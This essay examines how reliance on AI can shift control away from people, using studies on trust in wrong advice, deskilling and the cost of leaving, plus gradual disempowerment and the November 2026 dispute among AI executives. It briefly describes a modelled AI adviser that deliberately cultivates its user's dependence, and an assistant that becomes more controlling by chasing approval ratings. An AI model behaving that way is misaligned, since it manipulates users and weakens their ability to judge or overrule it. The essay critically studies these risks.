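Even if people and AI did form an evolutionary individual, it might not be an agent. In the experiment with red and green bacteria, selection acted on whole wells and favored the yellow ones, but only the experimenters had yellow as a goal. An agent also need not be an evolutionary individual. An insurer, for example, can pursue profit for a century without leaving descendants.

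Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, similarly distinguishes evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones. People and AI could form either without the other. Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing memories of events that both person and AI can use and correct over time. Current systems reach the middle levels in some settings, but nobody has shown that any system reaches the highest.

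Selection can eventually produce goals, as it did in animals, but it could also produce a combination of people and computers whose habits spread for reasons that have little to do with what anyone in it wants. Solé and colleagues suggest that pairs of people and AI might become units of selection over long periods, under pressures that are "increasingly opaque to human values". If an insurer found that its offices were evolving, it could predict that habits that cut costs would spread from one office to the next, but it would need a separate test to find out whether any office was pursuing low costs as a goal.

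## How dependence moves control from people to the system

Evolution would take many generations to turn people into parts of a larger whole. An adjuster in the invented claims office could lose most of her say over her work within a few years, without merging with anything. It could happen in four steps:

1. Delegation: she lets the system make a judgement that she used to make herself.
2. Loss of practice: she gets worse at that judgement, or never learns to make it.
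3. Rising cost of leaving: she or her employer can no longer do without the system at an acceptable cost.
4. Adjusted goals: she starts to aim for whatever the system rewards.

Each step makes the next more likely but not certain, and the evidence gets thinner from the first step to the last.

### Accepting answers without checking them

Delegating a task makes sense when a machine is better at it, as a calculator is at long division. People lose control when they keep accepting wrong answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 tricky two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI assistant, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which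 answer to argue for, so it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. Apparently, people could barely tell from the conversation alone whether the assistant was reliable. They also trusted it from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the one experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

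The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier trial got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. An adjuster who had valued hundreds of floors would probably be harder to mislead.

Wrong advice can also make people overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who saw AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, and that paying them for accuracy only partly corrected this. The study's AI was designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect might be different with an assistant that is usually right.

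The best-supported remedy is prompt feedback. In the claims office, monthly retraining gives the machine plenty of feedback, but an adjuster who signs off on a figure that is too low may never learn of the mistake.

### What happens to unused skills

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who only monitor a machine lose the skill to take over from it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. AI software can mark likely polyps on the screen.

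*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the researchers did not assign procedures at random. If doctors used the AI for the patients most likely to have polyps, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

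*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
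|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for chance, the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors could reflect anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also made little difference to what those doctors found while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors.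 It is still unclear whether routine use of AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps.

There is stronger evidence for short-term effects, because researchers can assign people to use AI at random. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more without help. In the first experiment, those who had used AI got 57% of the last three right, compared with 74% for the others. Part of that gap may have come from excluding people who got too few of the earlier problems right, since weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment with 585 people used an unaided test to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

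How people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers got 65% right afterwards, while those who asked for hints or explanations got 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well beforehand. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the people who copied answers more likely missed some practice or got out of the habit of trying.

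This suggests two remedies, asking for hints and regularly working unaided, but neither study of doctors tested them. Not every skill is worth the effort of keeping, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she likes using satellite navigation. But an adjuster who can no longer value a floor can't tell when to overrule the system.

### Why leaving gets harder

Giving up an AI system can become expensive even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose the claims office once had 100 adjusters, who each settled 12 claims a day by hand. With the system, 40 adjusters settle 30 each, so the office still handles 1,200 a day. If the insurer switched the system off, 40 fully skilled adjusters would settle only 480. If lack of practice had slowed them to 8 each, they would settle 320, and the insurer would need 110 more adjusters working at that pace to handle 1,200 again. Most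 of the dependence comes from cutting the staff, which managers probably saw only as a way to save money.

An adviser could also make leaving harder on purpose. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI adviser that trades off answering well against cultivating its user's reliance. It compares the adviser to a business that can invest in winning customers and later profit from them because switching is costly. This theoretical result describes what an adviser could gain, and doesn't show that any existing assistant behaves this way.

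Some programmers turned down METR's study because they did not want to work without AI, which is some evidence that giving up AI already has a downside. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, and found more extreme cases. Some users consulted Claude before almost every action, asked whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed about limits on how many messages they could send. Single conversations can't show whether Claude made these people dependent or whether they turned to it because they were already struggling. The simulation of a user who relies more and more on a chatbot can't show this either, because loss of skill was one of its assumptions.

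An organisation can limit its dependence on the system by keeping enough people who can do the work by hand, making sure it can move its records to another supplier, and switching the system off now and then to see what happens.

### Goals that follow the reward

The last step is the most serious because a person who still has her own goals has a reason to resist. In the claims office, bonuses depend on a score that the AI system predicts. An adjuster might start out wanting to pay claims fairly, then choose high-scoring figures to protect her bonus, and after some years come to believe that "fair" means high-scoring.

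Sharma and colleagues rated conversations by whether Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for her, or take over actions that should express her values. The severe form of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Less severe cases were more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

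They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some acted on it. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, 0.018% would be 18,000 a day. The true rate could be higher, since many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

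The researchers did not detect anyone who had taken on value judgements that weren't their own, but they point out that this would be hard to see in a transcript, particularly if the user hadn't noticed it. So nobody has yet measured the fourth step, though the study found an incentive that could encourage it. Users gave a thumbs-up to the riskier conversations more often than to conversations in general. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings could make it more controlling just by giving people what they liked at the time. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when the study came out, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations, but the results are unfavourable to the company.

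To guard against this, companies could ask users for ratings weeks later, when the users know how the advice turned out. People could also write down what they want before they ask an assistant, then compare it with what they end up doing.

No study has followed the same people through all four steps, so the full sequence is an extrapolation. Expert opinion doesn't replace that missing evidence. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) surveyed 386 experts, and 56% expected AI eventually to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Influencing a decision is different from controlling it, so the experts who agreed may have had very different futures in mind.

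### When institutions no longer need people

In all four steps, the system still needs the person. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose much more if economies, states and cultures stopped needing them. They called this gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises the argument.

Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms pay workers because they need the work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so they have to keep enough people content. A culture that stopped people from feeding themselves would have died out along with them. If AI can do the work, firms that replace people will tend to beat firms that don't, and a government that can tax machines has less reason to listen to voters. These changes reinforce one another, since people with less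 money usually have less political influence. People could end up with very little power without any AI system seizing it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that if machines do all the work, the income still goes to whoever owns them, and the owners are people. A few people would then probably hold nearly all the power. For the heads of the leading states and AI companies to lose control too, their AI would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what they want. The post's rough guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

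This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but an adjuster who owns no shares would lose her power either way.

Whether even the owners stay in charge depends partly on whether human control shrinks a company once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two insurers are the same size, and only one keeps people in charge of its decisions. If this makes that insurer 5% smaller but doesn't slow its growth, it still has 49% of their combined business a century later. If it instead lowers the insurer's annual growth by two percentage points, its share falls to a third after 35 years and about 12% after 100. Owners could easily accept the one-time loss. With slower growth, they would gradually lose most of the market to the company with nobody in charge, unless a law required both companies to keep people in charge.

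Jedlička objects instead that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In reality, people strike, sue, vote and protest. In the military historian Roland's metaphor, technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. There are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

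Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but some kinds of resistance work only while institutions need people. A strike by the claims adjusters would seriously disrupt the insurer today, but not once the system could settle claims without them. This also weakens another argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can wait and deal with the problems as they appear. They would understand the problems better by then, but might have less power to solve them.

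### Excluded or absorbed?

Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives at least as much reason to expect that people will be excluded from the larger system as that they will be absorbed into it. An absorbed person still does something the system needs, as a conscript does for an army, whereas an excluded person has little influence because nothing depends on her. One test of whether someone is still part of the system is whether her work would pile up if she stopped for a month.

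People could be absorbed into the system first and excluded from it later. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams work faster but their output reflects the human members' values less and less, those members could be partly absorbed for as long as the AI needs their help. In chess, that period lasted only 10 or 15 years.

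The right to refuse and to resign protects people whose work the system needs, but it gives almost no protection to people the system has already replaced. They need an income and a vote that don't depend on having a job.

### The argument of November 2026

AI industry leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about how much people should hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes their reasoning, refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Supporters compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

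Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, according to Castro, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

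Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples of such tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thinks this automation is often desirable, but would slow or stop some of it, for instance to limit job losses or keep AI from developing more powerful AI with too little supervision. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

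Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, although Castro says Amodei pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

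The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests, as Castro also observes. All of them say people should govern, and all of their companies sell systems that do more and more of people's work. Amodei's distinction is clear for one car or one drug but gets harder to apply as tasks add up. Settling one claim for a flooded kitchen is a task, but if the same AI system recommends the payout on every such claim in a country, and adjusters nearly always approve them, its recommendations amount to a policy on who pays for floods, even though no one voted to give it that role.

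*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more open to a handover than any of these executives. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. That may be true, but people would first need to know that the AI was well aligned. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one without outside feedback, so a society that had lost the ability to check AI's decisions would struggle to judge this.

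Mills also quotes Elon Musk, who expects superintelligence to make people "like pet Labradors". People would then be closer to being excluded from the system than absorbed into it, since a family may love its dog but doesn't need its help to run the household.

### Three questions for the claims office

For any particular system, it is more useful to ask who can change its goals, who can refuse its recommendations, and who can stop using it. In the claims office, people have more of these powers formally than they do in practice.

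| | Formally | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the goals? | Managers, who choose the score | Managers who notice that the office is pursuing low costs instead of careful work |
| Who can refuse? | Any adjuster, on any claim | Adjusters who can value the damage themselves and can afford a smaller bonus |
| Who can leave? | Any adjuster, and the insurer | Adjusters who can find other work, and the insurer once it has hired and trained many more people |

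The managers depend on the system but aren't absorbed, because they can still change its purpose. They do have to know when to change it, just as Wiener's operator has to know when to use a working off switch. An adjuster who has never valued a floor is partly absorbed. She doesn't set the goals, and her right to refuse is only formal, but she can resign. Resigning protects her less if every other insurer uses the same system.

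The insurer could measure adjusters' power to refuse the system's recommendations. Each year it could mix 100 recommendations for payouts that are far too low with the real ones. It would correct any that adjusters approved before paying customers. If adjusters caught 80 in the first year and 20 in the fifth, they would have lost much of their control even though their formal powers had stayed the same.

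To reverse this, the insurer could tell adjusters promptly about their mistakes and have them value one claim in ten without the system. Because adjusters work more slowly without it, at a rate of 8 claims a day each, the office would need 51 adjusters instead of 40 to keep up with its work. If practice brought that rate back up to 12, the office would need 46. A competitor that skipped the practice could still manage with 40.
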